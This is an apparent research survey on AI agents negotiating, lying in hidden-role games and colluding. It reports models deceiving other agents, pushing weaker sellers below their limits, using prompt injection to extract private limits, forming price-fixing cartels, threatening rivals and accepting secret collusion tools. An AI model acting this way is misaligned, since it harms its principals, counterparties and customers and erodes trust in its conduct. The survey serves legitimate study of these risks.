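An agent that knows its opponent's priorities should be able to get more out of a negotiation. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) tested this with a simulated car sale. The agents negotiated ten terms, including price, delivery date, warranty and colour, and each agent had private weights for how much it valued each term. The researchers told neither side, one side or both sides how the other ranked its priorities, and ran 100 negotiations under each condition.

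When only the seller had information about the buyer, the seller did worse and the buyer did better than when neither side had information. The seller's written reasoning showed that it understood the buyer's priorities early on, but it then moved its offers towards what the buyer wanted without getting enough in return. A shrewd seller would instead use that knowledge to bargain, for example by offering early delivery at a higher price to a buyer who needs the car quickly. Requiring agents to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer didn't make the final agreements more efficient.

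A model's understanding of its target is therefore poor evidence that it can exploit the target. This may not hold for current models, because the experiment used two models from 2025, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1.

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by having two copies of each trade two kinds of goods. The copies were given either the other side's ranking of the goods or the exact value it placed on them. Given exact values instead of rankings, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 made more counteroffers that raised their own gain but lowered both the other side's gain and the total. The combined gains of the two GPT-6 Sol copies fell from 98% of the maximum to 91%.

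In one example, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 that knew only each other's rankings swapped two units of each good, which produced the largest possible total gain. When they knew each other's exact values, one copy gave a single unit and received two. That copy gained more, but the total gain fell to 75% of the maximum. On average, though, exact values raised Claude Sonnet 5's combined gains from 72% to 86%, so the effect of information depends on the model.

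These newer models can evidently use what they know to take a larger share. They did so when both sides had the same exact figures, so they didn't need to mislead each other about what the goods were worth to them.

### Deals worse than no deal

Besides accepting a small share of the surplus, a target can agree to a price beyond its own limit, which leaves its owner worse off than if there had been no deal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports how often this happened and who the other party was.

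Five models played buyer and seller against each other and against copies of themselves, making 25 pairings. Each pairing negotiated over the same 600 products, for 15,000 negotiations in total. A price that suited both sides existed for 400 of the products but not for the other 200. The agents could send each other messages, but they made and accepted offers through separate commands, so it was clear which prices were binding. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) almost certainly describes the same work, although it names neither the models nor the winner.

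| Model | Share of surplus as buyer | Share of surplus as seller | Sold below its own minimum when no price suited both |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 77% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 73% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 50% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 58% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 58% | 1.9% |

Sellers usually did better than buyers, partly because the seller named the first price. Matches between copies of the same model show how much of an advantage the seller has. DeepSeek-V3 split the surplus almost evenly with its own copy, while o3 as seller took 68% of the surplus against its own copy and 88% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 20-percentage-point difference arises because Flash is a weaker buyer than o3, so it would not appear in a test that used only stronger targets.

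As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller. Despite its high opening prices, o3 closed 96% of its possible deals as a seller, and it closed 98% as a buyer. Flash conceded fastest as a buyer. It got the smallest share of the surplus and still closed only 86% of its possible deals.

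The most important result is that GPT-4.1 and Flash sold below their minimums in hopeless cases only when the buyer was o3, which isn't visible in the last column of the table. With o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 did so in 11.5% of these cases and Flash in 9.5%. Each model's average over the five buyers is exactly one-fifth of its rate against o3, so its rate against the other four was zero. If the sellers had just been bad at arithmetic, they would have made some losing sales to the other buyers too, so something about the way o3 bargained led them to sell at a loss.

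Bergemann and colleagues think that o3's aggressive bargaining pressured the weaker sellers into these deals. But their measures track offers and prices, so they can't show whether o3 also lied. All five models had instructions that recommended high opening demands and pressure tactics, so the results reflect o3's capability rather than its propensity. There were also few losing sales (23 and 19, out of 200 cases each), and all five models date from 2025 or earlier.

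Training can make an agent more or less willing to accept a bad deal. The same researchers trained two small Qwen3 models on examples of bargaining, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but made them close fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then brought the number of deals back up, but the models lost some of the surplus. The reward was the same whether an agent sensibly walked away or accepted a deal worse than none, so a developer who trains agents this way may teach them to give in.

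### Markets with real owners

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents traded the real belongings of 69 of the company's employees for a week in December 2025. Unlike simulated buyers and sellers, these agents acted for people who could complain about the deals. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend, and the employees could not step in once trading began.

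Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each agent had an even chance of running on Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one market counted, an all-Opus one that produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants didn't know which one it was until they had answered a survey.

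The same items were for sale in every market, so Anthropic could compare agents by the prices they got, without knowing anyone's reservation price. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are substantial, since the median price was $12. In one case, the same buyer bought a broken folding bicycle from the same seller for $38 when Haiku was selling and $65 when Opus was. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each.

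Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose their own trading partners. Opus may therefore have got better prices partly by finding more eager buyers, which takes skill but doesn't involve influencing anyone.

People with the weaker agent hardly noticed the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. The group was too small to rule out a moderate preference, and people may care more about getting an item they like than about paying two dollars less. But participants saw the results of all four markets side by side. An agent's owner ordinarily sees only one result and has no other to compare it with, so a lack of complaints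 is poor evidence that the agent's opponents treated it fairly.

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that in retail price negotiations, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than buyers whose agents were as capable as the seller's.

### The model and its instructions

Some Project Deal volunteers asked for an aggressive negotiator and others for a friendly one. Sellers who asked for an aggressive one got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. Once Anthropic adjusted for those prices, aggressive instructions had no detectable effect on either selling or buying.

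Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for something better. Anthropic then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions.

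The participants had also ranked ten books themselves, so Anthropic could check how well each agent's preferences matched its owner's. For a random pair of these books, the agent preferred the same one as its owner 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The market's shortcomings came mainly from the agents' limited information about their owners, not from poor trading. An agent can therefore get its owner a disappointing book even when no other agent has misled it.

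A tournament at MIT shows that instructions can matter a great deal even when all the agents use the same model. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, asked 253 people to write instructions for a negotiating agent running on GPT-4o-mini, then had every agent bargain with every other over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. Their early analysis covers about 120,000 negotiations, and Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports a final total of more than 180,000.

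The researchers scored each set of instructions for warmth, which includes friendliness and empathy, and for dominance. Warm agents reached more deals and left a better impression on their opponents. In the two negotiations with several issues to settle, they also earned more points overall. Among completed deals, though, warm agents claimed less and dominant agents claimed more. Leaving out failed negotiations may explain part of that difference, since a warm agent may reach agreement with stubborn opponents that would have walked out on a cold one, and those deals are likely to be poor. The scheduling experiment described earlier showed a similar trade-off between winning the preferred slot and reaching any deal.

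Two of the successful agents used very different methods. The overall winner planned before each offer, considering its goals, its possible concessions and the other side's priorities. Another agent, among the best at claiming value, used prompt injection to try to make its opponents reveal private information. If Ben's assistant reveals that he will pay at most $100, Ana's can hold out for $99. A ranking by surplus would not separate such an agent from honest ones.

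### Skill or manipulation

Winning a large share of the surplus is weak evidence that an agent manipulated its counterpart, because a good bargainer is supposed to win one too. When Ben sent his assistant to buy a desk from Ana's, he knew that hers would be trying to get a high price. He has no fair complaint if Ana's assistant opened high, gave ground slowly and described the desk truthfully, but he does if it invented a rival buyer.

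Even professional negotiators have not settled where the line between the two falls. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side, before it sends its own agents to negotiate for users.

A high opening price is a borderline case of manipulation, but it makes more sense to call it skill unless it comes with a false claim about the item's value. Almost anyone who sends an agent to bargain expects the other side to start high, and few would object on reading the exchange afterwards. It could still qualify as manipulation if the term means exploiting biases, as Akbulut and colleagues propose. High opening prices work on people partly through anchoring, a bias in which the first number mentioned pulls later judgements towards it, and language models seem to share this bias. In AgoraBench,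 Gemini 1.5 Pro paid an average of $445 for a camera when the seller opened at $550, and $432 when the seller opened at $520. The higher prices that Opus got in Project Deal also look like skill. Opus opened at $60 for a lab-grown ruby that Haiku had offered at $40, and several interested buyers then bid the price up to $65.

Researchers can use three tests to separate skill from manipulation, each of which needs its own baseline.

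#### False statements

The most direct test compares what the influencer said with the facts of the scenario. As in the review experiment, this test misses made-up claims that those facts don't cover.

Some false statements don't matter. One Project Deal volunteer asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck, and the agent told a seller that its boots had holes from so much walking. Nobody was supposed to believe this. Another agent, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, said it had just moved into a new place. This was also untrue, but it wasn't an obvious joke and had no clear bearing on the deal.

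Bluffs about one's own limit are harder to judge. If Ana's assistant says it can't go below $80, the statement is false, but many people would expect it from a negotiator and discount it. An agent can also mislead others about what it wants. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis and colleagues found that some trained negotiating agents learned to feign interest in an item they didn't value so that they could later concede it. Nobody had programmed the tactic. Researchers can detect it by comparing an agent's stated preferences with the private values they gave it, but they still have to decide whether the target's owner would object.

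Counting lies doesn't show whether they worked. To find out, researchers can go back to just before a lie and rerun the rest of the negotiation many times without it. Suppose the desk sells for $85 on average when Ana's assistant claims to have a rival buyer, and for $70 without that claim. The lie then raised the price by $15, or 25% of the surplus, and any remaining advantage came from something else.

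#### Deals beyond the target's limit

A deal beyond the target's reservation price is a much clearer sign that something went wrong than one that leaves the target a small share of the surplus, because the target's owner had already ruled out that price. It is also easy to detect automatically.

The target may have made the mistake by itself, however. In an example from Stanford HAI, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone, but the buyer's agent paid $900, apparently because it mistook a discount from the usual $1,000 for a good deal. The useful figure is therefore how much more often a target breaks its limit against one influencer than against others. The comparison between o3 and the other four buyers provides this figure, and it is the best evidence here that one model can push another into harming its owner. It doesn't show whether the buyer used lies or threats, since a seller might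 also lose track of its own minimum when a buyer calmly repeats a low offer.

The test also misses manipulation that stays within the limit. If a lie about a rival buyer raises the price of the desk from $70 to $85, Ben still gains $15 because his limit is $100. The limit itself may rest on a false belief. Suppose the desk has woodworm, which Ana's assistant hides, and Ben would pay only $60 for such a desk. A price of $85 looks acceptable against his stated maximum of $100, but he has lost $25. Researchers should compare the price with what the item is really worth to the target's owner.

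The limit can also change for good reasons. If Ana's assistant truthfully points out that the desk comes with a matching chair, Ben may be glad to pay $110 for both. An owner who sets a fixed limit may not have anticipated such an offer, so some apparent violations will be good decisions.

#### Deciding again with full information

The third test is whether the target would accept the deal again if it knew everything relevant. This test comes closest to the earlier definition of manipulation, and it can detect omissions as well as lies. Ben's assistant would refuse to pay $85 once it learned about the woodworm.

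Full information shouldn't include the other side's reservation price. On learning that Ana would have taken $40, Ben's assistant might refuse to pay $85 even if Ana's had been honest throughout. Exact limits can change how models bargain when nobody has misled anyone. Erdogan and colleagues had two copies of a model bargain over a single item, and scored each result like this:

score = 4 × buyer's gain × seller's gain ÷ surplus²

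An equal split scores 1 and no deal scores 0. A price of $85 for the desk would score 4 × 15 × 45 ÷ 3,600, or 0.75. When the agents knew both exact limits, rather than only whether a mutually beneficial price existed, Grok 4.7's average score fell from 0.71 to 0.17, while GPT-6 Sol's rose from 0.71 to 0.83. If a target like Grok 4.7 rejected a deal after learning the other side's limit, the rejection might reflect its reaction to such figures more than how it was treated.

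A workable rule is to correct every false statement and add any missing fact that affects what the item is worth to the target's owner. Such facts include the woodworm but not the lowest price Ana would have accepted.

Asking an agent whether it would still accept the deal can miss the effect of a lie. After learning that the rival buyer never existed, Ben's assistant might sensibly accept $85 again, because that is still better than no desk. Reopening the negotiation with this correction and seeing where the price ends up is more informative. A second round of haggling may lower the price by itself, so the baseline is a negotiation that reopens with no new information. If the average price falls from $85 to $80 without the correction and to $70 with it, the correction accounts for $10 of the drop.

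All three tests could miss prompt injection. An agent can trick its target into revealing the target's limit without saying anything false, and the resulting price will fall just inside that limit. The target might accept the deal again, because its limit hasn't changed. Researchers also need to check whether the target disclosed private information. If it did, they need to check whether it did so because the other agent told it to, since some targets give such information away without being tricked.

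None of these tests covers harm to people outside the negotiation, such as customers who pay more because sellers' agents have agreed to fix prices.

The losing sales to o3 would be a good test case. Researchers could search the 42 negotiations for false claims, delete any they find and replay the negotiations without them. If GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still sold below their minimum, the cause would have to be o3's pressure or the sellers' own weakness, and a rule against lying would not protect the people they were selling for.

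## Lying to other models in games with hidden roles

An agent can bargain well without lying, but games with hidden roles make deception much harder to avoid. In Werewolf (also called Mafia), a few players secretly belong to a hostile team and win by staying undiscovered, while the majority wins by finding them. The video game Among Us works similarly. Researchers running a game know every player's role and what each player has seen, so they can check the players' claims against the facts.

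Researchers were studying deception in games before today's agents existed. Meta's Cicero (2022) played at human level in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances they are free to break. Meta had trained Cicero to be honest, but *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) recounts later research showing that it deceived other players anyway. In Werewolf Arena (2024), language models played Werewolf against each other and bid for the chance to speak. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) reports that Werewolf Arena recorded who won and who was eliminated, but not which statements were lies.

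### One round of Werewolf

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the version of Werewolf that runs on Kaggle, Google's platform for AI competitions. Two of the eight players are Werewolves, who know each other. Each night, the Seer can check one player's role and the Doctor can protect one player. The other four players are Villagers with no powers. The village wins by voting out both Werewolves, and the Werewolves win once they make up half of the remaining players.

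Suppose players 2 and 7 are the Werewolves and player 6 is the Seer. During the night, the Doctor protects player 5, the Seer checks player 2 and learns that it is a Werewolf, and the Werewolves kill player 4. In the morning, the moderator announces that player 4 is dead and was a Villager. The seven survivors speak in turn, for at most two rounds. Player 6 claims to be the Seer and accuses player 2. Player 2 replies that it is the real Seer and that player 6 is a Werewolf. The survivors then vote.

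If player 6 gets the most votes, it leaves the game and the moderator reveals that it was the Seer. The lie has removed the Werewolves' most dangerous opponent, but everyone now knows that player 2 was lying. A competent Werewolf has to take that exposure into account before it speaks.

The platform logs every message, vote and use of a power, and which players could see it. It also keeps the reasoning that each player writes privately. With this log, a researcher can separate lies from mistakes:

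| Statement | What the speaker knew | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Player 6 accuses player 2 | It had seen player 2's role | True |
| Player 2 claims to be the Seer | It is a Werewolf | Lie |
| Player 3 agrees that player 6 is a Werewolf | Only what the others had said | Honest mistake |

### Elo ratings

A model that wins 60% of its games against weak opponents may be worse than one that wins 50% against strong ones. Elo ratings, which come from chess, correct for this. Each player has a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts how often one player will beat the other:

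expected win rate of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

If A is rated 1700 and B 1500, the exponent is −0.5. Ten to the power of −0.5 is about 0.32, and 1 ÷ 1.32 is about 0.76, so a 200-point lead means that A should win 76% of the time. After each game, the ratings move towards the result:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected win rate)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how fast ratings change. With K at 32, A gains about 8 points for beating B and drops about 24 for losing, because a loss was less expected. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so a rating of 1700 in one tournament can't be compared with 1700 in another.

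In games with hidden roles, researchers give each model two ratings, one for deceiving and one for detecting deception. With a single rating, a model that wins 70% of its games as a Werewolf and 30% as a Villager could score the same as a model with the opposite record, even though the first would be a dangerous influencer and the second would be a good choice for checking other agents' work.

### Deceiving and detecting in Among Us

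*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) introduced this pair of ratings in a text version of the game of the same name. Five crewmates do chores around a spaceship while two impostors pretend to do them and kill crewmates when nobody is looking. When a player reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors talk for three rounds and vote on whom to eject. The models received the rules but no examples of how to deceive.

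An impostor's deception rating rises when the impostors win and falls when they lose, with the crewmates' average rating treated as the opponent's rating. Crewmates' detection ratings work the same way. All ratings started at 1500. Over 2,054 games among 18 models, reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet earned much higher deception ratings than the rest. Smaller models without such reasoning did about as well at detection as the leading models. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that frontier models were improving more at deception than at detection.

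That would be a problem for using models to supervise other models, but the design may explain part of the result. Each game mixed different models, with two impostors against five crewmates. Four poor detectives can outvote an excellent one, which makes detection ratings more similar even if the models' skills differ widely. Crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks, and impostors by surviving until the 50-step limit, without anyone detecting or deceiving particularly well.

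### Standings in 2026

Filling each team with copies of one model avoids the first of these problems. Clocktower Radio, a website that ranks models at the game Blood on the Clocktower, does this. The game resembles Werewolf, but every player has a special power and dead players keep talking. As Clocktower Radio's *How It Works* explains, each match consists of two games with the same roles, and the models swap sides in between. The ratings come from a Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of Elo that fits all the results at once. The standings from May 2026 covered 27 entries, including these:

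| Model | Rating | Games won as good | Games won as evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1737 ± 72 | 83% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1712 ± 73 | 69% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 1699 ± 57 | 76% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1697 ± 70 | 77% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1691 ± 62 | 81% | 45% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1684 ± 77 | 67% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1617 ± 70 | 66% | 40% |
| Grok 4.3 | 1538 ± 61 | 55% | 43% |
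| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1218 ± 93 | 13% | 37% |

The top models' margins of error overlap, so there was no clear winner. The ranking also depends on which side a model plays. MiMo ranked first overall because it was the best at playing the good side, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, which ranked sixth, won most often on the evil side. DeepSeek V3.2 was far better at deceiving than at detecting deception, much as it had been better at persuading than at resisting persuasion in the Adversarial Resource Extraction Game.

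Even so, the two skills are much more strongly correlated here than in that game, with a correlation of about 0.73 between win rates as good and as evil across all 27 entries. Much of what the ratings capture is probably general competence, such as keeping track of a long game. The results of *SocialGym* (2026), a tournament of 18 games among ten models, also fit this explanation. Its six strongest models were rated higher in hidden-role games than in games with complete information, while the four smallest were rated lower.

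Kaggle's Werewolf tournament was much larger, with 31,472 games among eight models available in February 2026. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used a rating that splits each model's performance by role, with zero as break-even. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first at 0.10%, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash Preview (−0.36%), GPT-5.2 (−1.12%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (−1.31%). GPT-5 mini was last at −6.78%. The game tests honest persuasion as well as lying, because the Seer has to get a true claim believed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did badly in that role.

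Newer ones have since replaced most of these models. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a suite of ten games for the same platform, which includes poker and bargaining but no game with hidden roles. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had models play many matches of Blood on the Clocktower. He reports that they carry out elaborate secret schemes together and expose each other's, but are still limited in planning over a long game.

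### How much of a win is deception

The rules of a game can change who wins without changing how well the players lie. Before their tournament, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro Preview play all eight seats in 500 games under each of several rule sets. Under the standard rules, the village won 73% of the time, because the Seer could reveal itself at once and have the Doctor protect it every night, which the Werewolves could not counter effectively. The village's win rate fell to 57% after the researchers stopped the Doctor from protecting itself or the same player twice running, made tied votes harmless and rotated the speaking order. Because the same model played both sides throughout, the Werewolves' higher win rate came entirely from the rules.

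Luck also affects the results, since a Seer that happens to check a Werewolf on the first night has a large advantage. Playing thousands of games will average this out, but the results still won't distinguish skill at lying from skill at planning.

#### Scoring each statement

WOLF tries to separate them by scoring every public statement in an eight-player game of Werewolf. After each one, the speaker privately records whether it was deceptive and, if so, whether it left something out, distorted a fact, changed the subject or made something up. The other players privately judge it too, and give a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Each player's suspicion of the speaker then becomes:

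new suspicion = 0.7 × score for this statement + 0.3 × previous suspicion

If a player's suspicion is 0.3 and they score the latest statement at 0.8, their suspicion rises to 0.65. One odd remark can therefore raise suspicion sharply, but a run of innocent ones soon lowers it again.

The Werewolves won 70 of 100 games, the village won 10, and the other 20 had no winner. Average suspicion of Werewolves rose from about 52% to 62% during a game, while suspicion of Villagers stayed near 45%. Agarwal and colleagues see this as evidence that longer interaction helps expose liars.

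The judgements of single statements are much less encouraging. When players flagged a statement as deceptive, the speaker had also labelled it deceptive about 72% of the time, only slightly above the 69% of all statements that speakers labelled deceptive. Flagging every statement would have been right 69% of the time, while the players' overall accuracy was 52%.

The speakers' labels are also doubtful. Villagers, who have little to hide, called 107 of their 150 statements deceptive, nearly the same share as the Werewolves (56 of 74). The Villagers seem to have counted ordinary caution as deception. The study's summary also reports that Werewolves were deceptive in 31% of turns, which conflicts with these counts. On average, 58% of observers flagged an omission and 40% a fabrication, compared with 51% for a truthful statement. This is the opposite of Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that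 omissions go unnoticed while fabrications get caught, though there were only 28 fabrications, so the order could easily change in a larger sample. WOLF's design improves on counting wins, but its results provide little evidence yet of how well models lie.

It is better to judge a statement against what the speaker knew. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses statements from Among Us that a separate model had compared with the player's knowledge. The model judged each statement twice, and the researchers kept only those on which both judgments agreed. They left out statements that mislead without asserting anything false. This makes the labels more reliable but discards a lot of the deception, because impostors use evasive wording more than outright lies, according to earlier research cited in *Lies We Can See* (2026).

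Judging statements without knowing what the speaker knows is riskier. In *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of Werewolf in Chinese, five model judges could tell a player's side from a single utterance better than chance. This doesn't show that the judges had detected lies, because a Werewolf and a Villager have different goals and will talk differently even when both are telling the truth.

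#### Reading the model's internal state

A model may say something false because it has lost track of the game, and a researcher who sees only its words can't always tell this from lying. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso therefore studied the internal signals of one of the models, Microsoft's Phi-4. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes these signals as input, on examples of honest and dishonest text from outside the game, then tested it on the game. The probe scored 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception, on the same kind of scale as the evaluation-awareness scores described earlier, where guessing gives 0.5.

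The second figure is weaker evidence that a probe can detect deception than it appears, because a probe could score well by recognising that the model is playing an impostor. Nearly all the deception came from impostors, and the prompt tells each player its role. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their methods might work for uninteresting reasons like this.

*Telling FIBS* provides a way to check whether a probe detects lies or only roles. Its 6,464 statements include true ones by impostors and false ones by crewmates, so a speaker's role doesn't reveal whether a statement is a lie. Crewmates rarely lie unprompted, so the researchers had the models replay 1,616 situations with an added instruction to assert a particular falsehood. Those lies are somewhat artificial, but a probe that recognises only roles would fail on them.

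### Familiar games

People have discussed Werewolf and Among Us online for years, so a model may have learned standard bluffs from their games. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso accept that models probably know the rules of Among Us and know that deception helps. But they argue that a model still has to invent a lie that fits the situation, such as an alibi that no surviving player can contradict. This is a fair answer if the goal is to measure capability, since a lie copied from a human player works just as well on the target. But it doesn't show that the skill would carry over to other settings, which is one reason to prefer the realistic work tasks that Smith and colleagues used.

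Training experiments give a rough idea of how much carries over. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on three social games and tested it against the much larger Gemma-3-27B. Its win rate rose from 33% to 81% on those games, but only from 39% to 54% on three games it hadn't trained on. Prompting alone added about 6 points. Most of the improvement was specific to the training games, though the 15-point gain on unfamiliar ones is substantial. That gain includes better teamwork and deduction as well as better lying.

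### When nobody assigns the liar

The rules of Werewolf permit lying, so a model that lies well in the game has shown a capability to deceive but not a propensity to do so. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso make the same point about their own ratings. The permission is useful for testing capability because it gives models less reason to refuse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually refused to deceive in the work reviews described earlier, yet in Blood on the Clocktower it won 46% of its games on the evil team, above the average of 40%.

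Measuring propensity requires a game in which players can lie but don't have to. Casey and colleagues built one called Four Bridges, in which four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food and one is a death room. An agent alone with food earns 2 points, two agents sharing a food room earn 1 each, and larger groups earn nothing. An agent in the death room loses a point. One agent knows which room that is, and the others don't know that anyone does.

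If the informed agent tells everyone what it knows and the four agents spread over the three food rooms, two of them have to share, so each gets 1.5 points on average. If one of the others goes to the death room instead, the informed agent can have a room to itself and earn 2. Deception therefore earns it an extra half a point, while the victim loses 2.5.

Each of eight models was the informed agent in 49 games. The models behaved deceptively in 73% of games overall, from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. More capable models from the same company were no more honest. These figures depend on a broad definition of deception that includes saying nothing. Grok 4.6 mostly kept quiet or went along with a plan that put another agent in the death room. The two Claude models usually went further and proposed the death room to another agent. Casey and colleagues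 placed only one of the 392 games in the false-statements category.

Deception made little difference to the results. At least one uninformed agent entered the death room in 94% of all games, and in 81% of games where the informed agent openly identified the room. If four agents spread out evenly over four rooms, one will always end up in the death room, whether or not anyone lies. The game therefore tests willingness to deceive well but skill at deception poorly.

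The original objection also still partly applies. The instructions told every agent to maximise its score and told the informed agent that its knowledge was secret, which a model could reasonably take as permission to deceive. Casey and colleagues concede that models may take deception less seriously in a game than they would in real use.

The models' behaviour changed sharply when the researchers told all the agents that one of them knew the death room, without saying which agent. The share of games with deception fell from 90% to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5, while Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 remained highly deceptive. The number of games classified under false statements rose from one to 42, of which 28 were Grok's. In nearly all of these games, the informed agent denied knowing anything when the others asked.

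## Collusion and the recruiting of other agents

Collusion is cooperation between agents against the interests of the people they serve or of third parties. The Werewolves in a game of Werewolf know from the start who is on their side. Deployed agents usually have no such team, so those that want to collude have to find each other, agree on a plan and keep to it.

### How a coalition forms and holds

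Collusion starts when one agent proposes a plan and others join. The members then have to stick to it, even though each may gain by breaking it. Suppose three agents sell the same lamp, which costs each $10. Customers buy 30 lamps a week from whoever is cheapest, and will pay up to $16. If all three charge $16, each sells 10 lamps and earns $60 a week. An agent that drops its price to $15.99 sells all 30 and earns almost $180 that week. If the other two respond by selling at cost from then on, it earns nothing more.

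Staying in the agreement earns $60 for each remaining week, so undercutting pays only when fewer than three weeks are left. If all three agents know when the market closes, each has a reason to undercut just before the others do, and the agreement may collapse much earlier than that.

Selling agents that all gain from a high price can agree on it without manipulating each other. The customers lose, but no seller has deceived or threatened another. A seller has reason to manipulate a partner that would otherwise refuse, perhaps because its owner forbids price-fixing, or a member that is about to leave. It could keep that member in the agreement by lying about the closing date or by threatening a price war. A coalition can also manipulate outsiders, for example by talking another seller out of entering the market. How often a model colludes is therefore a poor measure of how well it manipulates.

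### Partners that need no persuading

In experiments published in August 2026, Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game. All of them paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent pointed out that a price war would hurt everyone's margins, and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. The argument was true and the other agents had the same goal, so persuading them took little skill.

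The agents still matched each other's prices to the penny when they could see only a public list of prices. Anthropic counts this as collusion, but matching prices alone are weak evidence, because sellers competing fiercely would also end up at the same price. The important measure is how far the price stays above cost, which Anthropic doesn't report.

Agents may also act alike because they are similar. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same moment chose the same name for their branch of the code. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by defecting while its partner cooperates, the agents could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Similarity can therefore help a coalition form and make it collapse all at once. Because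 similar agents may act alike without being recruited, any test of recruiting needs a baseline.

Training also affects how readily a model colludes. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that after Anthropic trained Claude on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses. These behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8.

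### Turning a refusal into acceptance

Most research on collusion gives agents the means to collude and observes what they do. In a 2025 experiment with double auctions, for instance, where both buyers and sellers submit prices, agents acting as sellers coordinated with each other. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) instead asked whether an agent would accept the means to collude.

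The main setting was Liar's Bar, a bluffing game for four players. Each player puts cards face down and claims that they match a target card, and the next player can challenge the claim. Before play, one agent was offered a secret tool, either a private channel to another player or private strategic hints for the two of them. If it accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed.

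The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of the 12 models still accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, while the other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. Zeng and Rudzicz then changed the description without changing the tool. The table gives acceptance rates for the private channel.

| Model | Described as unfair | Described neutrally | Ethical concerns raised |
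|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The neutral description still made clear that the tool was private and exclusive, but did not mention that it was unfair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from never accepting the channel to always accepting it. A recruiter might therefore succeed just by leaving out the objection, without a clever argument or a false statement.

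Zeng and Rudzicz tested whether the two models accept anything that sounds harmless by offering them ordinary analysis and guidance tools with similarly neutral descriptions. The models accepted these at most 37% of the time, so general compliance doesn't explain the result. Claude also refused tools that were openly available to every player, which Qwen2.5-72B accepted every time, so Claude's original refusals are weaker evidence of a sense of fairness than they seem.

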